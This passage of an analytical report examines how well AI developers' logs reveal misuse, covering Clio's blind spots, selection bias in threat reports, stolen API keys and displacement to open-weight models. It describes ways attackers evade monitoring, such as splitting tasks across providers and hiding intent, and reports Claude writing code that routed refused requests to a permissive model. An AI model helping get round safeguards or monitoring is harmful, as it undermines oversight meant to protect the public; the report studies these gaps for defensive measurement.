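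But even the safety runs leave out some customers, such as the "trusted organizations" with zero-retention agreements that Tamkin and colleagues mention. Anthropic presumably chose these customers with some care, so malicious users are probably rarer among them than elsewhere. However, a malicious employee at one of them, or a thief with a stolen access key, would be working where Anthropic searches least. Anthropic's June 2026 rule requiring 30 days of retention for its most capable models narrows this gap for those models only.

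Retention limits also affect safety teams. The five-year retention period applies only to consumers who let Anthropic train on their chats, and the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* lists 30 days for those who don't. Apart from flagged conversations, a search of an opted-out user's history therefore covers only the past month. Someone who spreads a harmful project over six months can leave a much less complete record by opting out of training.

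### What Clio can't find

Tamkin and colleagues list five "fundamental limitations" of Clio, which better models or prompts would not remove.

Clio can't determine intent because it has only what the user typed, and a burglar and a locksmith can ask the same question about a lock. A careful user can also split a project into harmless-looking parts and send them to different companies' models, so that each developer has only part of the project.

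Clio analyses only conversations, so it can't show what people did with the answers. Its results are also specific to Claude.ai, because other models have different abilities and attract different users.

Clio's privacy protections remove detail. Clio prompts the summarising model to leave out private information, which Tamkin and colleagues define broadly enough to cover a business with 15 employees or a village of 100 people. The protections did well in a test on 5,000 conversations, where an automated auditor found private information in about 10% of the originals, 1.5% of the summaries and none of the final cluster descriptions. But if a dozen accounts were harassing the same shopkeeper, the shopkeeper's name would be the clearest link between them, and the summaries are meant to leave it out.

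The last limitation is the most serious for catastrophic risk. Clio finds patterns across many conversations, and Tamkin and colleagues say it is not useful for finding "a single example of extreme misuse". One cause is the way k-means chooses its clusters. Suppose that one strange conversation lies at a distance d from the nearest cluster centre. Giving it a centre of its own would reduce the total squared distance by about d². The algorithm could instead use that centre to split a group of m ordinary conversations, which would reduce the total by m × s, where s is the average saving per conversation. Splitting the ordinary group is better whenever

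s > d² / m

For a group of 1,000 conversations, s needs to be only a thousandth of d², so the strange conversation rarely gets its own cluster.

The later steps make a single conversation even harder to find. Clio names a cluster after reading 50 summaries from it, so if it picks them at random, the summary of any one conversation in a cluster of 1,000 has a 5% chance of being read. Even if that summary is read, the model is instructed to describe what the conversations have in common. Even if the conversation formed its own cluster, the threshold would remove it in research runs.

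Average scores can also hide a single concerning conversation. Tamkin and colleagues' comparison with the safety classifiers used only each cluster's average rating for how concerning its conversations were, on a scale from 1 to 5. If 99 conversations in a cluster score 1 and the other scores 5, the average is 1.04. The paper's chart omits clusters that average below 1.75, so this one would not appear.

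Anthropic could instead read the conversations with the highest individual scores, but its classifiers already screen conversations one at a time. Classifiers can catch a single case of a harm they were trained to recognise, and Clio can reveal an unfamiliar type of harm if enough people are involved, but both can easily miss a harm that is new and rare.

### How far platforms differ

Programming accounted for 4.2% of messages in the ChatGPT study. The researchers contrast this with Anthropic's first Economic Index report, which used data from December 2024 and January 2025 and in which programming made up 33% of work-related conversations.

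The two figures measure different things. Chatterji and colleagues attribute part of the gap to differences between the companies' users, but they also note that Anthropic's study included only requests that might involve an occupational task. Their own ChatGPT study included everything, including recipes and small talk. It also counted messages, while Anthropic counted conversations, and the two teams used different categories.

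The ChatGPT study's figures for work-related messages allow a fairer comparison. The share of these messages seeking technical help fell from 18% in July 2024 to just over 10% a year later. This category includes mathematics and data analysis as well as programming, so it overstates the programming share. Even 18% is little more than half of Anthropic's 33%, which suggests that much of the difference is real.

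A developer therefore can't assume that another company's logs look like its own. A hazard that arises mainly when people write software will probably make up a larger share of Claude's traffic than of ChatGPT's. Chatterji and colleagues argue that their ChatGPT data should be closer to the average chatbot user, because ChatGPT had more than ten times as many visitors as Claude in April 2025. That argument is good for common uses but weaker for dangerous ones, because the people responsible for those may avoid even a very large service.

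Usage also differs between products from the same company. In the January 2026 Economic Index, 74% of API use was for work, compared with 46% on Claude.ai. Teaching and coursework tasks made up 16% of Claude.ai use and 4% of API use.

People also move between products, which can look like a change in behaviour. In the ChatGPT study, the share of messages asking for technical help fell from 12% to about 5% in a year. Chatterji and colleagues suggest that programmers may have moved to the API and to coding agents, which their data did not cover. Anthropic reports a similar move, with the share of computing and mathematical tasks falling by 18% on Claude.ai and rising by 14% on its API between August 2025 and February 2026. An analyst with only the chat logs might have concluded that people were losing interest in programming with AI. Dangerous requests could likewise fall on one product because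 the people making them had moved to another.

### Public collections of conversations

Outside researchers rarely get access to developers' logs, so many use public collections of chats. Anyone can read the individual conversations in these collections, including rare ones that an aggregation threshold would hide. But the collections have their own selection effects.

WildChat contains conversations from people who got free access to OpenAI's models through the researchers' chatbot and agreed to have their conversations published. LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from a website where visitors try out and compare different models. Tamkin and colleagues ran Clio on both collections and found that they differed clearly from Claude.ai conversations. Coding made up 15% to 25% of conversations in all three, but WildChat contained many requests to write prompts for Midjourney, an image generator. LMSYS-Chat-1M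 had more attempts to test what models could and would do, including a large cluster of requests for extreme sexual, hateful and abusive content.

Abusive requests are therefore probably more common in LMSYS-Chat-1M than on ordinary chatbots. Conversations about carefully planned crimes are probably less common, since few people would plan a crime on a service that publishes its transcripts. ShareChat, a later collection, consists of conversations that people made public through chatbots' share links. It probably contains too many funny, impressive or alarming exchanges, and too few that would embarrass the user.

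Online posts about AI have a similar bias. A study by Zao-Sanders collected examples from Reddit, Quora and online articles and ranked therapy and companionship as the most common use of generative AI. In the ChatGPT sample, only 1.9% of messages were about relationships and personal reflection, and another 0.4% were games and role play. Chatterji and colleagues think the online examples were probably unrepresentative, which is plausible, since people are more likely to post about an AI companion than about an email that AI rewrote. Even a small share can matter, though, since 1.9% of ChatGPT's traffic in June 2025 would be about 50 million messages a day.

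Developers also depend on volunteers' conversations to check their classifiers. To avoid reading private messages, Chatterji and colleagues compared their classifiers' labels with human labels on conversations from WildChat. For the January 2026 Economic Index, Appel and colleagues tested their Claude.ai classifiers on a small set of chats whose users had sent feedback, which gave the company permission to read them. They tested their API classifiers on internal and synthetic data. They acknowledge that neither test set fully represents real traffic. People who disguise what they want are unlikely to volunteer their chats, so these checks can't show how often the classifiers mislabel conversations like theirs.

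## Reports on banned accounts: which dangerous users are caught

OpenAI's researchers removed banned accounts from their study of ChatGPT, but developers describe some banned accounts in threat reports, which they publish about misuse they detected and stopped. These reports cover spies, fraudsters and propagandists in far more detail than any study of ordinary usage does.

A threat report resembles a case series in medicine, which describes the patients with some condition who came to a particular clinic. A case series can show that a disease exists and how it develops, but not how common it is. The patients who stayed away may also have been much sicker or much healthier than those who came.

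### How a case reaches a report

A case appears in a report on banned accounts only if the attacker uses the developer's model, the activity attracts attention, and investigators look into it and find enough evidence for a ban. A case also needs detailed records to be included in a statistical study, and somebody at the company has to choose it for a published case study. Each of these filters removes some kinds of attacker more than others, and the effects multiply.

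Suppose 1,000 careless attackers and 1,000 careful ones use AI somewhere in the world. With invented but plausible rates, the numbers might shrink like this:

| Filter | Careless attackers left | Careful attackers left |
|---|---|---|
| Use this developer's model | 600 | 300 |
| Attract attention | 300 | 30 |
| Investigated and banned | 240 | 24 |
| Records detailed enough to analyse | 120 | 6 |
| Chosen as a published case | 6 | 3 |

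Before publication, careless attackers outnumber careful ones by 20 to 1. Publication reverses much of this bias because developers prefer to write about unusual cases. A third of the attackers in the final report would be careful, and readers would have no way of knowing that the developer missed 92% of the careful attackers on its own service.

Some of the users described in reports on banned accounts had revealed who they were. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes Iranian propagandists who reached Claude through VPNs and foreign phone numbers, then repeatedly named their locations, institutions and roles in conversation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a few workers at a Cambodian scam operation who identified themselves to ChatGPT, for example by giving their occupation as "scammer" when asking for tax advice.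 People who hide their purpose better are less likely to appear in either report. In biology, Anthropic likewise considers openly malicious intent a sign that someone is not very sophisticated.

This also affects estimates of how much misuse there is. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as they use it to commit them. But a person checking a suspicious message usually says so, while a scammer may ask only for a translation, so the true ratio is probably lower.

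Which users are caught also depends on what investigators are already looking into. Anthropic found a network of about 70 fake news sites through its existing investigations into influence operations in the region. Even after investigators find a group, most of its accounts may look harmless. Anthropic linked nine accounts to a Russian group that was developing software for military drones, and eight of them had done only ordinary freelance work.

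The September report covers operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The company says that it chose the most notable and novel cases, and that they are not typical misuse. Counting them would therefore reveal little about which kinds of misuse are common.

### Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts

A more systematic study, *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic banned more accounts than this, but the study included only those with enough detail to map onto MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of cyberattack methods. The catalogue groups specific techniques under 14 broader tactics, such as avoiding detection.

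The researchers produced a summary of each account's activity, extracted the techniques from the summary and matched them to the catalogue. This gave 13,873 observations. Anything a summary left out is missing from the counts.

Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, which combines the attacker's profile, the model's contribution to the requested harm, and the actual or potential impact. They added these parts instead of multiplying them because multiplying would have given a zero to someone who had built working malware but had no known victim. The score measures how concerning a case is and does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

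The selection rule affects how to read several of the results. For example, all 13,873 observations fitted the catalogue, but the researchers had chosen accounts whose techniques they could map to it. An account doing something entirely new would have been less likely to enter the study.

The catalogue also has no entry for an AI linking the stages of an attack and carrying them out with little human involvement, which is what made the highest-scoring attacker dangerous. Anthropic calls this attacker GTG-1002 (GTG stands for Generative Threat Group, the company's label for people who abuse AI). GTG-1002 used Claude Code in this way in an espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025, which compromised government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. It scored 100, but its 30 techniques across 13 tactics were comparable to those of dozens of medium-risk accounts,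 and several low-risk accounts used more than 30. An analyst who ranked accounts by the number of techniques would therefore have overlooked the most serious case in the study.

Eighty percent of the accounts misused Claude Code. Attackers may well prefer it because it can both act and give advice. But Anthropic can follow work in Claude Code more easily than work done through the API, so Claude Code users were probably more likely to leave the detailed records that the study required.

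Guru and colleagues also found that an attacker's technical skill correlated only weakly (0.28) with the rest of the risk score. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports that the least skilled attackers used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. Anthropic concludes that AI now lets unskilled people do work that once required expertise. That may be true, but the selection of accounts could produce the same pattern. If skilled attackers are best at hiding their most dangerous work, many cases that combine high skill with high risk will be missing from the data, and the correlation will be weaker among the attackers Anthropic caught than among attackers in general.

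### The rise in higher-risk accounts

The share of accounts that scored medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the study period to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues interpret this as a sign that AI is helping attackers carry out more sophisticated operations, but accept that better detection may have contributed.

We can calculate how much better detection would need to be to explain the whole rise. It is easiest to work with odds, meaning the number of higher-risk accounts for each low-risk one:

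odds in the study = true odds × (chance of including a higher-risk account / chance of including a low-risk account)

The more precise shares are 33.5% and 56.1%, so the odds that an account in the study was higher-risk rose from 0.50 to 1.28, or about 2.5 times. If the true mix of attackers never changed, higher-risk accounts must have become 2.5 times as likely to enter the study, relative to low-risk ones, within about six months. That is a large change, but it is possible if Anthropic introduced detectors aimed at the most dangerous behaviour. A smaller improvement in detection would explain only part of the rise. For example, if the relative chance rose to 1.5 times its earlier level, and 33.5% was the true share at the start, the true share would have risen to about 46%.

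Low-risk attackers may also have become rarer. If the number of higher-risk accounts stayed at 100 while the number of low-risk accounts fell from 200 to 80, the higher-risk share would rise from 33% to 56%. This could happen if safeguards frustrated people with simple requests and they went elsewhere. Guru and colleagues say that the number of attackers using AI is growing, but the two percentages aren't enough to establish that.

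A third possibility is that Claude improved. The score includes the model's contribution, so an attacker who made the same request in both halves could score higher in the second because a newer model gave more help. In that case the risk did rise, even if the attackers and their aims stayed the same.

It seems less likely that the explanation is fuller records. If Anthropic had recorded more about each account, the researchers would probably have found more techniques per account, but the median was 16 in both halves.

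The techniques changed somewhat. Observations of account discovery, in which an intruder looks for valid accounts inside a system, rose by 8.9%. Phishing fell by 8.6%, and the category that includes writing malware fell by 12%. This supports the researchers' view that attackers were moving from preparation to live operations. But the evidence comes from the same accounts as the risk scores, so better detection of activity inside networks would have raised both the scores and the observations of account discovery. Anthropic could separate the two explanations by running its newer detectors on the older traffic it still has records of, or by tracking what its older detectors alone would have found.

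### The 54 accounts that moved through a network

Only 54 of the 832 accounts (6.5%) used Claude for lateral movement, moving from one compromised computer to others in a victim's network. By comparison, 560 used it to develop malware. Guru and colleagues conclude that attackers mostly use AI to prepare attacks and rely on it less once they are inside a network.

Bans may have produced some of this difference. An attacker who asks for malware in March and is banned in April leaves no record of a break-in planned for May. In another form of the selective labels problem, the better Anthropic becomes at catching people during preparation, the less often later stages will appear in its data.

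Attackers may also switch to another model or another account for the riskiest stage. An attack can also finish before anybody notices. If detectors had a 5% chance each day of noticing an ongoing operation, they would notice 79% of operations that last 30 days, but only 14% of those that last three. Anthropic's September report describes one breach that went from first access to bulk data theft within hours. Investigators can still find such a case afterwards, but they have less activity to recognise.

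The 54 accounts had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts, and Guru and colleagues found no better marker of a high-risk attacker. Part of that gap may come from the scoring, which gives lateral movement one of the highest risk weights.

The number of accounts can also differ from the number of people using them. One person in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce fake news, according to the September report, while a reseller used a single account to serve more than a dozen customers. The 54 accounts could therefore represent fewer or more than 54 attackers.

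### Who stays on a monitored service

The September report describes a suspected Russian state espionage group, GTG-20006, that used Claude in its operations even though an American company monitors the service. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. It used AI at every stage, including to check whether security products had detected its malware and to rebuild the malware if they had.

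So at least some capable attackers keep using Claude. Perhaps it saved this group enough work to justify the risk of discovery. We can't tell from this case how many similar groups stopped using Claude or avoided it.

This group was probably easier to identify because it was already known. Anthropic says its attribution is consistent with public reporting that links the group to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian hacking group. Microsoft had also described one of the group's methods in July 2026. Investigators who found a new group would have no earlier reports to compare it with, and could mistake its espionage for ordinary crime.

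Other attackers keep their access by posing as other customers. The September report describes suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for stealing data and demanding payment. They stole AI API keys, the secret codes that identify a customer's software, from organisations they had broken into, and used one of these keys for about three weeks to attack other organisations. In a separate campaign, a French-speaking political hacker worked entirely on stolen keys for a month, which mixed the hacker's traffic with that of the keys' owners.

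When an attacker uses a stolen API key, the activity appears in the logs under the account of the honest customer who owns the key. An analyst who counted new or suspicious accounts would miss it. If the attacker sent 500 requests through an account that normally sent 50,000, the account's averages would barely change. Checks on new customers wouldn't help either, since the customer had already passed them.

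Stolen keys also make it harder to tell whether a ban has displaced an attacker. The developer might conclude that the person has left, but they may still be using the service under a customer's identity.

### Few cases on the strongest models

Anthropic's September report describes only one case of misuse involving its strongest models, Claude Fable and Claude Mythos. That case was illicit distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs without the developer's permission.

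Anthropic says the safeguards on these models greatly reduce their ability to perform harmful cyber tasks, which probably explains some of the absence. In June 2026, Guru and colleagues wrote that the company was still studying its most capable model before releasing it to the wider public, so attackers also had less chance to misuse it during the period the September report covers.

Lack of interest is a poor explanation, because at least one attacker wanted a stronger model badly enough to commit crimes to get it. This Russian-speaking criminal, whom Anthropic calls GTG-50020, attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days. The attacker's stated goal was access to a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, and every attempt failed.

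In one case, a researcher outside the United States exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about how highly dangerous bird flu viruses adapt to mammals. All of the exchanges used Claude Sonnet 4 or Haiku 4.5, which are among Anthropic's weakest models, because classifiers blocked such work on the stronger ones. Anthropic thinks these models gave limited help, mainly clerical work on data analysis and study design. It does not claim that the researcher intended harm.

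In this case the safeguards moved the activity from one Claude model to another, so Anthropic could still see it. In another case, in May 2026, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research on making a virus more transmissible. Anthropic investigated and found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where it isn't offered. The platform's developer had built a fallback that sent requests Claude would refuse to another company's model.

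After Anthropic banned the accounts, the operator regained access within days. The developer later wrote a test that failed if a sensitive prompt reached Claude instead of a more permissive model. Claude wrote much of the routing code, which the developer presented as a way to reduce excessive refusals. Anthropic could therefore see how the requests left its service, but not what the other model answered. If it had counted only dangerous requests to Claude, this rerouting would have looked like an improvement in safety.

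The distillation case fits this pattern. People who want propaganda or simple malware can often use a weaker model, but people who want to copy the strongest model's abilities need that model, so they have more reason to keep using it despite its safeguards.

### Attackers who use several models

Attackers can use more than one provider. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that it was increasingly disrupting people who appeared to use several companies' models. An influence operation that probably came from Russia used ChatGPT to write video prompts apparently intended for other models. A group of Chinese-language accounts used ChatGPT for phishing and malware, and researched how to automate more of the work with DeepSeek, a Chinese model. OpenAI could not confirm whether the group went on to use DeepSeek this way.

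OpenAI's February 2026 report contains a clearer example. In mid-October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, the Japanese politician who became prime minister. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month, the user asked ChatGPT to polish a status report on the same campaign. The operation had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help, and the user's reports described teams relying on locally run models. OpenAI's investigators then found that a hashtag from the status report had appeared on X and other sites.

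OpenAI learned what followed ChatGPT's refusal only because the user came back to polish the report. If the user had done that with another model, ChatGPT's log would have ended with the refusal, and an analyst could have counted the case as a success for the safeguards. The posts OpenAI found got little attention, but not because ChatGPT had refused to plan them.

Users can also split a job between models. Another user in the February report wrote articles about African politics with ChatGPT and apparently made images with Google's Gemini. Anthropic saw the same division in the Bangladeshi fake-news operation, where Claude wrote prompts for images it couldn't produce itself.

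OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes two groups, both probably from China, that used ChatGPT to write posts about American data centres and tariffs. OpenAI says it can't determine why they chose an American model, given the February evidence about locally run Chinese ones. Developers usually know little about why a particular attacker picked their service, which makes it hard to say which attackers are missing from their data.

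When each developer sees only part of an operation, each may also underestimate what AI contributed to it. In its October 2025 report, OpenAI found no evidence that its models had given cyberattackers new capabilities. It noted that most of their requests were innocuous and that the attackers probably used the results elsewhere. That conclusion may be correct for ChatGPT, but if three companies' models each supply a harmless-looking component of an attack, the companies' separate findings don't show whether the models together gave the attackers a new capability.

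### Tips from partners and public sources

Developers can reply that they also use outside sources to find misuse. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists intelligence partners and public sources among the ways its investigators find misuse, along with detection tools and the company's enforcement team. Partners and public sources can reveal misuse by an account that looks ordinary in the logs.

Outside tips help developers find influence operations. Anthropic credits them with leading it to two of the nine operations described in its September report. The investigative project All Eyes on Wagner pointed it to a Russian operation in the Central African Republic. OpenAI alerted it to people in Kenya who had returned to ChatGPT after earlier enforcement, which led Anthropic to an account producing fake grassroots posts. Social media companies also send tips, and OpenAI began investigating one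 Russian account after a lead from Meta.

One company's published report can help another link activity across their services. After Anthropic exposed an influence operation in 2025, OpenAI recognised that the same people had run an operation it had disrupted the year before. Neither company could have learned from its own logs alone that these people had used both services.

But tips are selective too. Journalists and social media companies can find propaganda because it is published, but people who design weapons or plan experiments leave much less in public. Anthropic describes six cases related to conventional weapons and attributes none of them to an outside tip. It says that governments, United Nations panels and outside investigators have traditionally uncovered such work from recovered hardware and public sources. The weapon may already exist by the time they find this evidence.

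Developers could also use tips to estimate how much they miss. Suppose partners independently identified 20 influence operations that had used Claude, and Anthropic had already found 15 of them. Its detection rate would then be about 75%, so if it had found 150 operations in all, the true total would be about 200. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way, by marking some animals and seeing how many turn up in a second catch.

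The calculation requires the two searches to be independent, and they probably aren't. Careless operations are easier for everybody to find, so the two lists would overlap too much and the 75% would be too high. The estimate also would not cover operations that nobody outside the company could notice, because they would not be on the partners' list.

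## Observation outside the platform: open-weight models and other providers

The American security expert Bruce Schneier predicted in *Report on the Malicious Uses of AI* (2025) that developers would soon be unable to observe the people who misuse AI. He was commenting on a report in which OpenAI described ten cases of abuse. He argued that models had not been good enough for such abuse a year earlier, and that "next year the threat actors will run their AI models locally".

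If he meant all threat actors, he was wrong, because in September 2026 Anthropic was still describing attackers on its own service, including a suspected Russian state group. But he could be right about most threat actors. People who have left a service don't appear in its threat reports, so only outside evidence can show how many have left.

Evidence that safeguards push attackers to other models has to distinguish people who left the developer's platform from people who never used it. Both groups are missing from the developer's logs, but only the first was displaced. A person who has used a downloaded model from the start provides no evidence about how attackers respond to safeguards.

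### Servers that strangers can reach

A person who runs a model at home normally leaves no trace that outsiders could find, but some people make their servers reachable from the internet, perhaps often by mistake. *Silent Brothers*, published in January 2026, describes a search for such servers by SentinelLABS, the research team of the security company SentinelOne, and by Censys, which scans the internet.

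The researchers looked for Ollama, a free program for running open-weight models on one's own hardware. By default, Ollama accepts requests only from the machine it runs on, but the owner can expose it to the whole internet by changing one setting. Scanners find exposed servers by trying to connect to them. Censys' *Ollama Drama* describes an earlier search that covered all 65,535 ports, the numbered channels through which a computer accepts connections. It found about 10,600 exposed servers, over a quarter of them on a port other than Ollama's usual one. Anyone who connects to an exposed server can also look up what its models can do.

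Over 293 days, the joint project found 175,108 servers in 130 countries. Far fewer were online at any one time, since 36% appeared in only one observation. About 23,000 appeared more than 100 times and accounted for three quarters of all observations. If the researchers counted each internet address as a separate server, a home computer whose address kept changing would count several times.

A Reuters article about the research, republished by Carrier Management (2026), adds a figure for potential harm. The researchers could read the system prompt, the standing instructions that tell a model how to behave, for roughly a quarter of the models. They judged that 7.5% of these prompts could enable harmful activity, or about 1.9% of all the models they observed. Because the prompts for the other three quarters are unknown, the worst-case bounds that Horowitz and Manski used for surveys put the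 true share between 1.9% and 77%.

The 7.5% figure covers only system prompts. A model with harmful instructions may never have harmed anyone, and a person can ask for a phishing email without writing a system prompt. SentinelLABS also gives a narrower count of at least 201 servers, about one in 870, with standard "uncensored" prompts that remove a model's safety limits. Some of their owners may only have wanted to avoid needless refusals.

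The published evidence consists of server settings, and neither the research report nor the Reuters article counts any crimes. OECD's *Open-Source AI Models Exploited for Criminal Activities Due to Security Flaws*, an AI-generated entry in an incident monitor, overstates this evidence when it claims that hackers are exploiting thousands of these models for crimes such as scams and phishing. A SentinelOne director did tell Reuters that some of the use was obviously criminal.

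The study also missed every server whose owner kept Ollama's default setting, as well as models run with other software or on machines with no internet connection. A careful criminal has good reason to stay in that hidden group. Like reports on banned accounts, the scan is therefore biased toward careless people, who are the easiest to find.

An attacker can hide even better by using somebody else's server. Many of the exposed machines require no password, so strangers can send them requests at the owner's expense. Nearly half can also call tools, which lets a model act on other systems. The study shows that a lot of unmonitored computing power is available, but it doesn't show who uses it or whether those people previously used ChatGPT or Claude. Many of the owners may never have had access to either product, since about 30% of the servers are in China, where neither OpenAI nor Anthropic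 offers its products.

### Abuse images and altered models

There is better evidence about images of child sexual abuse. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, report that altered open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic ones, citing sources that include the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove such images online. Investigators can study this crime from outside because people share the images, but they will miss those that the makers keep to themselves.

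Local models are attractive for this crime because one that fits on a home computer is good enough, while a commercial service is likely to refuse the request and report the user. Users also don't need the skill to remove a model's safeguards themselves. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a skilled team can remove the safeguards once and publish the resulting model for everyone else to download. Tse and colleagues work at Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, the Chinese company that makes the GLM models.

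A commercial image service that found almost no such requests in its logs would therefore be badly wrong to conclude that few people make these images with AI. This is the clearest known case of a harm that happens mostly where developers can't see it. But we don't know how many offenders were driven off a monitored service and how many never tried one.

The evidence is thinner for text models. Casper and colleagues point to thousands of open-weight text models that people have retrained to disable their safeguards, and to OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which had more than 3 million downloads a month. Neither number measures how many people misuse these models. One download can serve a whole criminal group, and an automated system may download the same model every day for harmless tests.

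### Why some attackers stay

Users' best reason to accept monitoring is that the strongest models are closed. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that the best open-weight models were an average of four months behind the best models overall between January and May 2026. For each day, Epoch found the most recent date on which the best model in the world was not clearly better than that day's best open-weight model. The standard for catching up was lenient, because an open-weight model only had to score higher in 5% of the simulations that Epoch ran to allow for uncertainty in the scores.

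If the open-weight model's actual score has to be higher, the lag grows to six months. For example, Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released on April 20, 2026, scored 151.6 on Epoch's index, above the 150.0 of OpenAI's GPT-5. But Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 the previous November, so by the stricter test Kimi was at least five months behind at release.

Epoch thinks its estimate may understate the gap, partly because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones. It also notes that leading companies don't always release their best models. This matters less here, because attackers have no reason to stay on a company's platform for a model that nobody outside the company can use.

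The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, measured how far leading open-weight models lag behind the frontier in hacking alone. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at four to seven months. On 70 short tasks, Z.AI's GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. On a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours to break into, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. Alexander Barry of Epoch later found a similar lag for GLM-5.3 in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

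| Source | What it measured | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General ability, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General ability, January to May 2026 | 4 months (6 by the stricter test) |
| AISI | Hacking, models released January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI | Hacking, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

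When the strongest models improve quickly, a model that trails them by months can be much less capable. The Decoder, a news site, reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperformed GLM-5.2 in a joint British and American evaluation but trailed the leading US models by a wide margin on offensive hacking. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated network with stronger defences than the earlier one. The two OpenAI models in the title broke into it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

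AISI had switched off the safeguards on those OpenAI models. An attacker on the public service would have to work with them on. What counts for the attacker is the difference between a strong model that sometimes refuses and a weaker one that never reports anybody. As a rough model, an attacker stays on the closed service if

(1 − r) × V_closed − q × C > V_open

V_closed is the closed model's value to the attacker if it never refused, and V_open is the open-weight model's value. The closed model refuses a share r of the work, q is the chance of getting caught, and C is the attacker's loss if caught.

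Suppose the closed model is worth 100 to a group of hackers and the open-weight model is worth 80. If the closed model refuses 10% of their work and they have a 20% chance of getting caught and losing 30, staying is worth 90 − 6 = 84, so they stay. If a new safeguard raises refusals to 20%, staying is worth only 74, so they leave. A spammer who values the open-weight model at 98 would have left before the new safeguard. Price can also make people leave. On hacking tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid $12.50 per task for Claude Opus 4.5 and estimated $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro.

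Because open-weight models lag behind, people who need to be ahead of someone else have the strongest reason to stay on the developer's platform. Hackers looking for flaws that defenders haven't found yet will want a model at least as good as the defenders have, and they will still want one next year. People who want to copy the strongest model have to use that model.

Someone with a fixed goal needs only a model that is good enough to achieve it. If closed models become able to do a task in February and open-weight models in June, that person has to accept monitoring for at most four months. Open-weight models have long been good enough for scam messages and simple propaganda, and they are now good enough for some serious attacks. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Jaeho Lee, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 could produce working attacks on widely used software for roughly $1,000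 each.

But the cost of equipment can keep people from running open-weight models themselves. Tse and colleagues note that the largest of these models need substantial computing power and expertise to run, so they expect misuse of them to come mostly from well-resourced groups. The servers in the Ollama study mostly held much smaller models. An amateur who can't run the best open-weight model might stay with ChatGPT or pay a company that hosts open-weight models. The hosting company may have logs of that use, but the model's developer doesn't.

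### When detected misuse falls

Suppose a developer introduces a new safeguard and then detects half as much misuse. Some attackers may have given up (deterrence), and others may have moved to another model (displacement) or stayed and learned to hide (evasion). The invented numbers below illustrate each case separately.

| | Attackers on the platform | Detected | Attackers elsewhere | All attackers |
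|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the safeguard | 500 | 200 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Deterrence | 250 | 100 | 500 | 750 |
| Displacement | 250 | 100 | 750 | 1,000 |
| Evasion | 500 | 100 | 500 | 1,000 |

The developer's log contains 100 detected attackers in all three cases, but only deterrence reduces the total number of attackers. Evasion is arguably the worst result for the developer, because it misses 400 attackers on its own service instead of 300.

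To distinguish deterrence, displacement and evasion, researchers would have to collect harmful output outside the platform, such as scam messages or malware, and work out which model produced it. If attackers had been deterred, harmful output from the developer's model would fall and nothing would replace it. If they had switched to other models, output from those models would rise. If they had evaded detection, the developer's model would be producing as much as before, even though the number of detected attackers had halved.

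It is hard to tell which model wrote a scam message. Developers can build hidden marks into a model's output or into the model itself, but Tse and colleagues say both are harder to maintain in open-weight models. A count of all scam messages, whatever their origin, would still help to separate deterrence from the other two explanations. The developer could test for evasion by hiring people to disguise harmful requests as attackers currently do, and measuring how many its systems catch.

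If three providers counted the same kind of request in the same way, a fall at one and a matching rise at the other two would suggest displacement. These counts would not include anyone who had moved to a local model. If a stronger open-weight model came out in the same month as the safeguard, it would also be hard to tell which had caused people to leave.

*Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) shows how hard it is to draw conclusions from total harm alone. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, thought that GLM-5.3 had matched the hacking ability of Claude Mythos, the closed model whose capabilities had caused alarm in April 2026. If monitoring had been holding many capable attackers back, harm should have risen once anyone could download a model that strong. More than a month after GLM-5.3's release, he saw little public evidence of much change.

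A wave of critical software flaws and reported hacks followed in October 2026. Lambert largely stood by his view but admitted he was nervous about it. Neither the quiet month nor the busy one settles the question. Criminals may need longer than a month to adopt a new tool, and finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. The number of known flaws also rises when defenders search harder, and they were using AI to do so at the time.

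### Displacement in ordinary crime

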